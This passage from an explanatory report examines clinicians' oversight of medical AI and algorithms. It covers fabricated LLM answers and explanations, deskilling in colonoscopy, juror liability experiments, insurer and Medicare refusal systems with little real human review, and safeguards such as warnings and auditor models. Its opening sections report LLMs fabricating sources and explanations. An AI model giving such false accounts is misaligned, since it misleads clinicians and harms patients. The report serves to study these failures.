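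At that rate, clinicians would miss about five of every six fabrications. If an answer contained three, and the chance of catching each was independent of the others, a clinician would notice at least one about 40% of the time and all three less than 1% of the time. More experienced doctors might do better.

Ashoo, a physician, explains why checking an AI's answer is hard. The doctor first has to confirm that the cited sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, which is fairly quick. The second step is to judge whether the model interpreted each source correctly, including its limitations and the patients it excluded. The third is to decide whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits this patient. An answer can pass the first two checks and fail the third. Doing all three properly repeats much of the work the AI was supposed to save.

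A correct answer can also come with a fabricated explanation. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025), which tested 142 trainee general practitioners on ChatGPT-4o's fabrications, treats correct answers with flawed explanations as a separate type of fabrication. A trainee who already knows the answer is right has little reason to read the explanation closely, and may end up believing something false that affects the next patient.

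The September study measured errors in general. A fabricated claim that a drug is unsafe for one ethnic group would be an algorithmic bias if doctors withheld the drug because of it. The results give no reason to think clinicians would catch that kind of fabrication more often than others, and it might be especially believable to a doctor who knows that some drug reactions do vary with ancestry.

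### Good advice that doctors don't use

Telling doctors to trust AI less would create a different problem, because they already fail to use much of its good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work either with access to an LLM or with conventional resources only. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

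On the same cases, the LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The doctors who could use it scored only about 2 points higher than those who couldn't. Some probably saw the right answer and rejected it. Others may have asked the model poor questions and never seen a good answer.

The trial took place in late 2023, and doctors may have become better at using LLMs since. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that the benefit may be larger when doctors are trained in AI or when the model is part of a collaborative workflow. But the physicians in the Pakistani trial had that training and still followed bad advice. Changes that make doctors follow good advice more often may also make them follow bad advice more often, as LLM explanations did for laypeople judging moles.

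Overrides help only if doctors reject wrong advice much more often than correct advice. Suppose a doctor rejects 20% of a tool's correct recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones. Assume for simplicity that rejecting correct advice always leads to a wrong decision and rejecting wrong advice always leads to a right one. The tool is biased and gives correct recommendations for 90 of 100 patients in group A but only 60 of 100 in group B.

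| | Right decisions if the doctor accepts everything | Right decisions with this doctor's overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 72 + 5 = 77 |
| Group B | 60 | 48 + 20 = 68 |
| Gap | 30 | 9 |

The overrides shrink the gap from 30 patients to 9, but more than half of the reduction comes from worse decisions for group A. This is levelling down, but a doctor causes it instead of a fairness method. With these habits, the doctor improves on the tool only where the tool is right for fewer than about 71% of patients.

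A hospital that counts only how often its doctors override a tool cannot tell whether they are protecting patients. Two doctors could each reject 20 of 100 recommendations, and one might be catching errors while the other discards good advice. To see the difference, the hospital has to know which recommendations were right and compare the results across patient groups.

### Whether AI erodes doctors' own skill

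Even a careful doctor can catch only the AI errors they have the skill to recognise. Deskilling, the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after relying on AI, would weaken that check, and patients in the group a tool serves worse would be harmed most. Suppose a tool misses 10 of 100 ill patients in one group and 30 of 100 in another. If a doctor finds half of those patients, 5 are still missed in the first group and 15 in the second. If the doctor's skill declines until they find only a third, the number missed rises to about 7 in the first group and 20 in the second.

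Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the system was automatically on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

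| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

On days without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 6 fewer patients per 100 than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

However, this was an observational study comparing two periods, and other things besides the use of AI changed between them. Poland suspended its national bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The extra patients may also have differed from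 the earlier ones in ways that age and sex don't capture.

Chance may explain some of the drop too. The two centres with the highest detection rates before AI had the largest falls, including one of 12.1 percentage points from a starting rate of 39.7%. After an unusually good three months, a centre is likely to have a more ordinary three months with or without AI, an effect known as regression to the mean.

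The third row of the table also complicates the deskilling explanation. Randomised trials have found that AI raises the adenoma detection rate by about 8 points on average, yet these doctors' rate was lower with AI than before they had it, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Deskilling could explain this if the doctors lost more skill than the software made up for. A change in workload or patients would be a simpler explanation for lower rates both with and without AI.

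The study measured errors in general, but Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the effect might be stronger for female patients. The evidence for unequal harm is weak, because the detection rate fell by 8.0 points in men under 60, compared with 6.7 in women under 60 and 8.1 in older women.

In the journal letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a different interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor whose software reliably spots growths may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing every fold of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle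 the question.

Two later studies found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
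|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. The less experienced doctors' final rate looks higher than their first, but the difference disappeared after adjustment, and they had also gained more than a year of practice. For the experienced doctors, the data were compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The Norwegian study therefore weakens the case that using AI erodes doctors' skills, but does not refute it.

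Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Deskilling might therefore be temporary, fading once doctors stop using AI. The outcome measures could also help explain the different results. The Norwegian study excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so any lost skill may have been in spotting small growths.

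A study by Okumura and colleagues, however, does not fit the idea of a temporary effect. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in *Endoscopy*, the study followed doctors for three years at one centre that used AI for some colonoscopies and not for others. Their unaided detection rates did not fall. Doctors who already found many adenomas got better at it, while those who found few did not change. Developers of the AI system co-wrote the study, and three years of practice could have hidden a small loss of skill.

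The evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy therefore comes from one study, whose result has serious rival explanations, and two later studies did not find it. None of the three tested a task in which AI replaces most of the doctor's reasoning, such as by suggesting a diagnosis. Doctors might lose different skills in those tasks.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with AI

A doctor who is able and willing to disagree with an AI may still think about what happens if the AI turns out to be right. Bernstein and colleagues studied this in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed in a patient who suffered permanent brain damage, and 682 read about a radiologist sued for missing lung cancer in a patient who died.

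Ordinary US adults acted as jurors and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers randomly varied the information about AI in the case description. The table combines figures from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*.

| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
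|---|---|---|
| The AI found what the radiologist missed | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| No mention of AI | About 56% | – |
| The AI found it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | – |
| The AI missed it too, and sometimes misses real bleeds | About a third | – |

Although the radiologist made the same mistake in every version, jurors in the brain-bleed case were 17 percentage points more likely to find the radiologist liable if an AI had been right than if there had been no AI. This difference disappeared when jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and forget that it makes mistakes. A radiologist's lawyer could therefore help by giving the jury the AI's error rates, if the hospital has measured them.

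These results give a radiologist a reason to agree with the AI even when it is probably wrong. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 scans for bleeding, a radiologist sees nothing on any of them, and 20 of the patients do have a bleed. If the radiologist clears every scan and all 20 patients sue, jurors like these would side with about 15 of them, compared with 11 without the AI. The radiologist can avoid these lawsuits by ordering another scan for everyone. That would mean 980 unnecessary scans, which the radiologist doesn't have to pay for or undergo. In Bettelheim (2026), *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bernstein warns of this kind of "defensive medicine", which raises costs and worries patients.

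But when the AI wrongly clears a patient and the radiologist agrees, the radiologist's risk of losing in court seems no higher than without AI, and may be slightly lower. Doctors therefore have no extra legal reason to look harder at a group of patients in whom the tool misses more illness. If the tool raises more false alarms in one group, those patients could get most of the defensive scans. These points about patient groups are inferences, because the experiment tested AI errors in general and did not vary who the patient was.

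Real trials also differ from a written case because jurors hear expert witnesses and lawyers on both sides, and argue with each other before they decide. The experiment did not measure how often patients sue, or whether radiologists change their decisions because they fear being sued. Bettelheim reports that there are still few precedents for how AI affects malpractice cases in fields like radiology. Doctors are worried, though, and in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield them from liability when AI products harm patients.

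How the radiologist uses the AI also affects jurors. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a second experiment by members of the same team, again about a missed brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before getting the AI's result and again afterwards. Of the 282 mock jurors, 74.7% of those who read the first version sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of those who read the second, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*

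Reading the scan twice almost eliminated the legal penalty for disagreeing with the AI, but in both versions the radiologist missed the bleed and the patient suffered the same brain damage. The experiment tested jurors' reactions, not whether double reading catches more errors. In the heart-sound study, physicians who judged each case before seeing the AI's answer did no better than the others once the AI failed. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading to protect its radiologists in court without making its patients safer. It would also have to give the radiologists time for the second reading.

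## Real cases in which reviewers lacked the time or power to intervene

Doctors in experiments can reject an AI's answer if they distrust it, but in five real systems, the people who handled the output often could not reject it, or had too little time for their approval to mean much. Most of these systems used formulas or simple rules instead of modern AI, but a nurse who isn't allowed to change a result can't correct it in either case.

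### A liver score that counts only five years

For most donated livers in the UK, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score helps decide which adult with chronic liver disease gets the first offer. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, introduced it in March 2018. Before that, transplant centres mostly chose among their own patients. The formula uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to estimate how much of the next five years the patient would live through with this liver and without it. The score is the difference between the two estimates.

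The five-year limit works against younger patients. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live for 3.2 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, a gain of 1.5 years. A 62-year-old would gain 2.6 years, from 1.8 to 4.4, and so gets the liver. The younger patient might have lived another 35 years with it, but the score doesn't count any years after the fifth. Five-year survival is a proxy label, much as cost was in the score for extra nursing care.

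The younger patient's surgeon cannot change the ranking. Surgeons can refuse a liver offered to one patient, but they can't give it to another patient on their ward whose need they consider more urgent. A refused liver goes to the next patient on the national list.

The Financial Times brought the problem to public attention in November 2023, when Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority for a transplant, however ill they were. Attia and colleagues (2024) modelled the score in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* and found that it favoured older patients over younger ones.

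Of the five cases, this one has the best evidence of harm to a particular group. Whether it is algorithmic bias depends on whether the difference has a medical reason. A patient who can survive longer without a transplant has a weaker claim to the next liver, and NHS Blood and Transplant has defended the scheme by pointing to fewer deaths on the waiting list. That argument supports giving weight to urgency, but it doesn't explain why a year of life should count if it comes in the next five years and not if it comes later.

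### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to help elderly and disabled people who would otherwise need a nursing home. Nurses used to assess each person and use their own judgement to decide how many hours of care they got each week. In 2016 the state kept the nurses' visits but had an algorithm set the hours. Nurses entered answers to a long questionnaire, and the software used about 60 of the answers to sort people into groups, each with a set number of hours.

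Colin Lecher reported for The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse who assessed her had no power to restore the hours.

Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, sued the state and learned how the algorithm worked. The company that installed it had used a version that did not account for diabetes problems. The software also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave incorrect results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. Some of the questions were also poor, and an assessor could record that a person whose foot had been amputated had no foot problems.

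The state reasonably wanted a formula to prevent two nurses from giving the same person different hours of care. But the nurses were the ones who saw the patients, and the state had removed their power to correct a mistake.

The courts ruled mainly on how the state had introduced the algorithm. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against its use. In May 2018 a state judge ruled that officials had adopted it without properly notifying the public, and barred them from using it. Arkansas switched to a different assessment in 2019.

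The coding error affected one group of patients, people with cerebral palsy, for no medical reason, so it was an algorithmic bias. No court found discrimination by race, sex or age, and an audit that compared only racial groups or the sexes would probably have missed the error.

### UnitedHealth's predicted length of stay

Many older Americans get Medicare through private insurers, in plans called Medicare Advantage. After a hospital stay, the insurer decides how long to pay for a nursing home or rehabilitation. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict for this. The tool compared each patient with records of about six million others and estimated how many days of care the patient would need.

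Employees could disagree with the estimate, but in 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told them to keep stays within 3% of it, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Even if managers applied the target to an employee's whole caseload, 20 such patients could exceed their estimates by a total of only four days, which is too few to give one patient an extra week.

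In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and that patients won more than 90% of their appeals. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps staff and families plan care and coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria.

The lawsuit treats the 90% figure as the tool's error rate, but the figure cannot establish that rate because it covers only refusals that were appealed. The families say that only about 0.2% of members appeal. At that rate, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals, of which at least 180 would succeed. The other 99,800 patients might have had equally strong cases, or they might not have appealed because their cases were weaker.

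In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, including one for breach of contract. UnitedHealth had told members in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The judge did not rule on whether the company had broken that promise.

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations provided firmer evidence that refusals increased. It reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare had refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, but it did not prove that nH Predict caused the rise. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* reports that large insurers' algorithms for this kind of care often ran without human oversight. This evidence concerns wrong refusals in general and does not show that one group of patients fared worse than another.

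### Seconds per decision at Cigna

At the insurer Cigna, a doctor signed every refusal. The company's PxDx system checked whether a patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for a particular test or treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could refuse it together with many others.

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused about 60,000 claims in a month. The longest that this doctor could have spent on each is easy to work out:

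20 working days × 8 hours × 3,600 seconds = 576,000 seconds

576,000 seconds ÷ 60,000 claims = 9.6 seconds per claim

This assumes the doctor took no breaks and did no other work. At the average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the month's refusals would have taken 20 hours. At either speed, the doctor would not have had time to read a patient's records, although many state laws require a physician's decision before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds.

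Cigna replied that PxDx was not AI and that it sped up payment for routine, mostly cheap procedures. The company added that the checks took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. But patients could still get the bill. ProPublica described a doctor who needed an independent review to overturn a refusal to pay for a blood test costing about $350. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

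Patients sued in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue. A simple rule can often be right, so ProPublica's figures on how little time the doctors spent don't show how many refusals were wrong. They also don't show whether the refusals affected one group of patients more than another.

### Medicare's AI pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the US government runs itself, rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 it began requiring approval for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR, is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers about 6.4 million people, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*.

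One technology company in each state uses AI to check requests for treatments such as steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, chose these treatments partly because it considers them prone to waste or fraud.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal to confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's criteria. Approvals need no such review. When the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, could not finish its software in time, it told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

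The payment scheme gives the companies a reason to refuse procedures, because they earn a share of what Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for one. A consultant quoted by Think Global Health suggests that the share could be 20%. At that rate, a company would earn about $1,000, before other adjustments, for refusing a $5,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. CMS lowers the payment for inaccurate or late decisions, but only by 5–10%, according to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. After a 10% reduction, the company would still earn about $900.

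CMS has other ways to discourage wrong refusals. It audits the companies and can withhold their pay or remove them from the pilot. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The company covers the cost of each new review, gets at most one payment per patient for the same procedure, and loses that payment if the refusal is overturned.

These protections depend heavily on doctors and patients persisting. DLA Piper (2026) and CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) explain that they can formally appeal only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused the claim. A patient who cannot risk having to pay for the procedure may never get to appeal.

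### Approvals and refusals in the pilot

The figures available by December 2026 come from different sources and cover only some of the states:

| State and company | Result | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, Cohere Health | 62% approved at first, 84% after physician review | The Washington Post |
| Oklahoma, Humata Health | 88% approved immediately, the rest sent to a physician and nurse | Humata's chief executive |
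| Washington, Virtix Health | More refusals than approvals in the first three months | CMS records released to EFF |

Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* also reports the Texas figures, which suggest that human review can make a difference. Of every 100 requests, 38 did not get initial approval. Physicians then approved 22 of those, or 58%, so they were not simply confirming the first check's results. The figures don't show how many of the remaining 16 refusals were correct, or how long the physicians spent on them.

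It is also hard to say whether 16% is high. Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. But KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that insurers refused at least one in eight standard requests in 2025 across three markets, including Medicare Advantage. The pilot also covers only procedures that CMS already suspected were overused, so more refusals might be justified.

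Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS Innovation Center, said some difference from Medicare Advantage was to be expected at the start. Cohere's chief medical officer, Brian Covino, expected approvals to rise as doctors learned which documents to send. If he is right, some patients were refused treatment because of paperwork and not because they didn't need it.

Virtix's record in Washington is harder to defend. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that CMS wrote to the company in March 2026 about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". CMS later ordered a corrective action plan over late decisions, according to healthcareuncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. EFF counted more than 20,000 refused requests in three months. If its count covers the same two contractors as CMS's status report,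 those refusals came from Virtix and one other company.

Appeal results are scarcer. In June 2026, members of Congress wrote to CMS asking for appeal rates in each state (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports that patients win more than 75% of appeals in Medicare Advantage, but that figure is not a substitute for the pilot's own results.

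### Long waits and disputed responsibility

Patients can also lose out when their requests are delayed rather than refused. The companies were supposed to answer within three days, but one request in CMS records waited 83 days. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter in early February, some for 23 days. Zyter, the Arizona company, had sent no decision letters when CMS wrote to it later that month.

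Genzeon, the New Jersey company, took "full responsibility" for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems after a rushed start and said they had not affected its clinical reviews. Hanson notes that CMS's letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. The Office of Sen. Cantwell's *Snapshot Report* says 16 hospitals in Washington reported waiting four to eight weeks just for approval of procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Doctors' offices in Ohio told CMS about patients in tears from pain while they waited. The hospitals and doctors' offices have a stake in the outcome, but a count of refusals would miss the harm from waiting that they describe.

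Sources disagree even about who makes the final decision. CMS says licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, concluded in May that the programme effectively transfers decisions on some claims to the companies. An engineer at one of those companies, speaking anonymously to Think Global Health, said that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the AI differs little from older software for checking claims. Humata and Cohere referred questions about the data to CMS.

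Patients have even less information. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old with a painful back condition who was refused a steroid injection three times. After the third refusal, Magnuson learned that AI had made the decision. The official rule required a clinician to confirm each refusal. Either this did not happen, or Magnuson could not see the clinician's part in it. Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care* reports that when Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was asked about oversight at a Senate hearing, he said only that the programme was "supposed to have a human supervisor".

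None of these figures compares refusals by race, sex or income, so they show possible errors in general, not algorithmic bias. EFF asked CMS for any bias tests of the companies' software, and says it is still unclear whether the programme has safeguards against bias. No such tests appear in the list of records released so far, but CMS is still releasing documents.

The pilot was still running in early December 2026. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering its repeal. A House committee approved a ban on funding it, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot going expires on 11 December.

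### Who gets a mistake corrected

When reviewers have only seconds per case or must meet a manager's target, their signatures are weak evidence that they made the decisions themselves. The share of refusals they reverse is more informative. But like a count of doctors' overrides, it means little unless someone also checks which decisions were right.

Publishing the criteria is of limited help. In Arkansas, lawyers had to sue to find the errors. The UK's liver formula was public, but its effect on younger patients still took years to attract wide attention. Patients, and even most doctors, cannot work out who will rank lowest from a list of 28 variables without seeing results broken down by age.

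Appeals can create further inequality. Stanford researchers cited by Think Global Health warn that people often find the process intimidating, and someone who is seriously ill or has nobody to help with the forms is probably less likely to try. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 80% of appeals succeed. If 10% of the first group and 2% of the second appeal, 80 people in the first group and 16 in the second get their refusals overturned. An insurer that looked for the tool's mistakes among successful appeals would find five times as many in the first group, even though the tool made the same number in both, and might fix those first.

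## Which safeguards make oversight work better

Successful appeals reveal mistakes late, and mostly those affecting the patients best able to complain. Other safeguards can work earlier by changing what clinicians see when they make a decision, hiding doubtful AI output, or checking the tool and its reviewers across many patients.

Making doctors more suspicious is not enough. The biased tool in the earlier example gives correct advice for 90 of 100 patients in group A and 60 of 100 in group B. We again assume that rejecting correct advice always leads to a wrong decision and rejecting wrong advice always leads to a right one.

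| | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions, group A | Right decisions, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 20% | 50% | 77 | 68 |
| Doctor becomes more suspicious | 40% | 70% | 61 | 64 |
| Doctor becomes better at spotting errors | 20% | 70% | 79 | 76 |

Both changes shrink the gap between the groups from 9 patients to 3, but suspicion does it by making decisions worse for everyone. A good safeguard therefore has to make clinicians reject more wrong advice without making them reject more good advice. To reduce algorithmic bias, it also has to work for the patients the tool serves worse, which few studies have checked.

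### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

The simplest safeguard is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments with 616 students and online volunteers. They used their earlier task, in which people diagnose an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. The simulated AI was wrong about 10 of the 60 pictures, all with the same mixture of cells.

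In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two experiments, the warning was a general one that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of picture the AI got wrong.

| Warning | With AI, warned | With AI, not warned | After AI, warned | After AI, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
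| "20% wrong" | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| General warning | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| General warning, repeat experiment | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

The general warning roughly halved these errors in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third while the AI was on. In the third experiment, people who never had the AI's help misclassified only 4% of these pictures in the first phase, while warned participants made eight times as many errors.

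The warning may have worked better once the AI was turned off. Warned participants then did not make significantly more errors than participants who had never used it, while unwarned participants still did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, which weakens the evidence that the warning protected people.

Vicente and Matute recommend stating a tool's error rate instead of its accuracy. In the first experiment, people who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct misclassified 20% of the pictures in question, a rate between those of the other two groups. Their results did not differ significantly from those of the group who read that 20% were wrong, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the wording matters.

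The warning in the first experiment did not make people do worse on the pictures the AI got right. That is encouraging, but the task was so easy that anyone who looked carefully could tell which recommendations were wrong. A doctor with a difficult case would learn from a warning only that some of the advice is bad, not which advice.

These experiments tested a systematic error unrelated to any social group. A warning about algorithmic bias could be more specific, for example by telling doctors that a tool misses 30% of ill patients in one group and 20% in another. The warning would have to be true, though. Vicente and Matute cite research in which people trusted a fair model less after reading a warning that it was biased.

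### A traffic light for each recommendation

A more precise warning would mark the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who had earlier shown that planted errors misled AI-trained doctors, tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained planted errors.

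Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues, which the trial's registry entry describes. At the top of the panel was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below it, each recommendation had a rating and a coloured light. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) had each stated how confident they were in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

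- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was at least that high but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% average 80%, so the light is red. Ratings of 95%, 95% and 92% average 94%, so the light is orange.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that a small change to the screen can help trained doctors use an LLM's advice, though the benefit could be slight. The physicians got both cues together, so the trial cannot show whether the traffic light alone would have worked.

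It is also unclear how much the cues would help in a clinic, where far fewer than half of the recommendations should be wrong. For example, the cues might raise scores by 18.2 points when a recommendation is wrong and lower them by 3 points when it is correct, because some doctors reject correct recommendations marked orange. If half of the recommendations were wrong, the average score would rise by 7.6 points. If only one in ten were wrong, it would fall by about 0.9 points (0.1 × 18.2 − 0.9 × 3).

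The trial measured the effect of wrong advice in general, and the traffic light might not catch algorithmic bias, because it depends on the three LLMs detecting a bad recommendation. They may do that well when researchers have inserted a medical error, but LLMs can share a bias. All ten models in the eating disorder experiment diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in white patients with the same symptoms. Three such models might well give a biased diagnosis a reassuring colour. The LLM judges in the Rwandan evaluation also missed possible bias that local clinicians noticed.

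Other safeguards used at the point of decision have less supporting evidence. Heatmaps barely helped clinicians resist biased models, and cognitive forcing did not improve performance in the heart-sound study that Neely summarises.

### Hiding predictions that are probably wrong

A hospital could hide doubtful AI advice instead of marking it. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tested this with a second, "auditor" model that estimates whether the first model is likely to be wrong about a patient. If so, the clinician sees no prediction and decides alone.

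The simplest of the three auditors uses the first model's predicted probability and uncertainty, along with the clinician's own assessment. It learns from past patients which combinations tended to go with errors. A hospital using this version would have to record the clinician's assessment before showing the AI's. The other two auditors use decision trees, one to predict errors and one to predict high uncertainty.

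The researchers used about 60,000 emergency department records from Nashville and more than 360,000 from Boston. In the triage task, the AI predicted which arriving patients would die or need intensive care within a day. In the discharge task, it predicted who would return within 30 days.

Brown and colleagues took the original decisions from the records and simulated how clinicians would have responded to the AI. The simulated clinicians changed a decision only if the AI rated the patient as sicker than they had. They always followed the AI's higher rating for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. They followed it 20% of the time for everyone else.

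The table gives the AUC for each arrangement, where guessing would score 0.5.

| | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians see every prediction | Clinicians see only what the auditor allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

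Auditors helped most where the AI was worse than the clinicians. In the discharge task, seeing every prediction made the simulated clinicians much less accurate, and the auditors prevented most of that harm. In triage, where the AI was better than the clinicians, the auditors also removed much of its benefit.

A hospital that knew this could do almost as well without an auditor by using the AI for triage but not for discharge. An auditor beat all the alternatives only at discharge in Nashville, where the score was 0.009 higher than for clinicians alone. An auditor can also be far too cautious. When the researchers replaced the triage AI with an artificial one that was right 95% of the time, one auditor left Nashville's score at 0.772, the same as for clinicians alone. Showing clinicians every prediction would have raised it to 0.941.

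Unlike the warning and traffic-light experiments, this study compared groups of patients, measuring the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates between white and non-white patients, patients under 50 and older ones, and men and other patients. For the realistic AI, hiding doubtful predictions was often fairer than showing all of them. Where the AI predicted better than clinicians, using auditors did not make decisions less fair than those clinicians made alone. Where clinicians predicted better, their decisions alone were fairer than those made with auditors, or the difference was not statistically significant.

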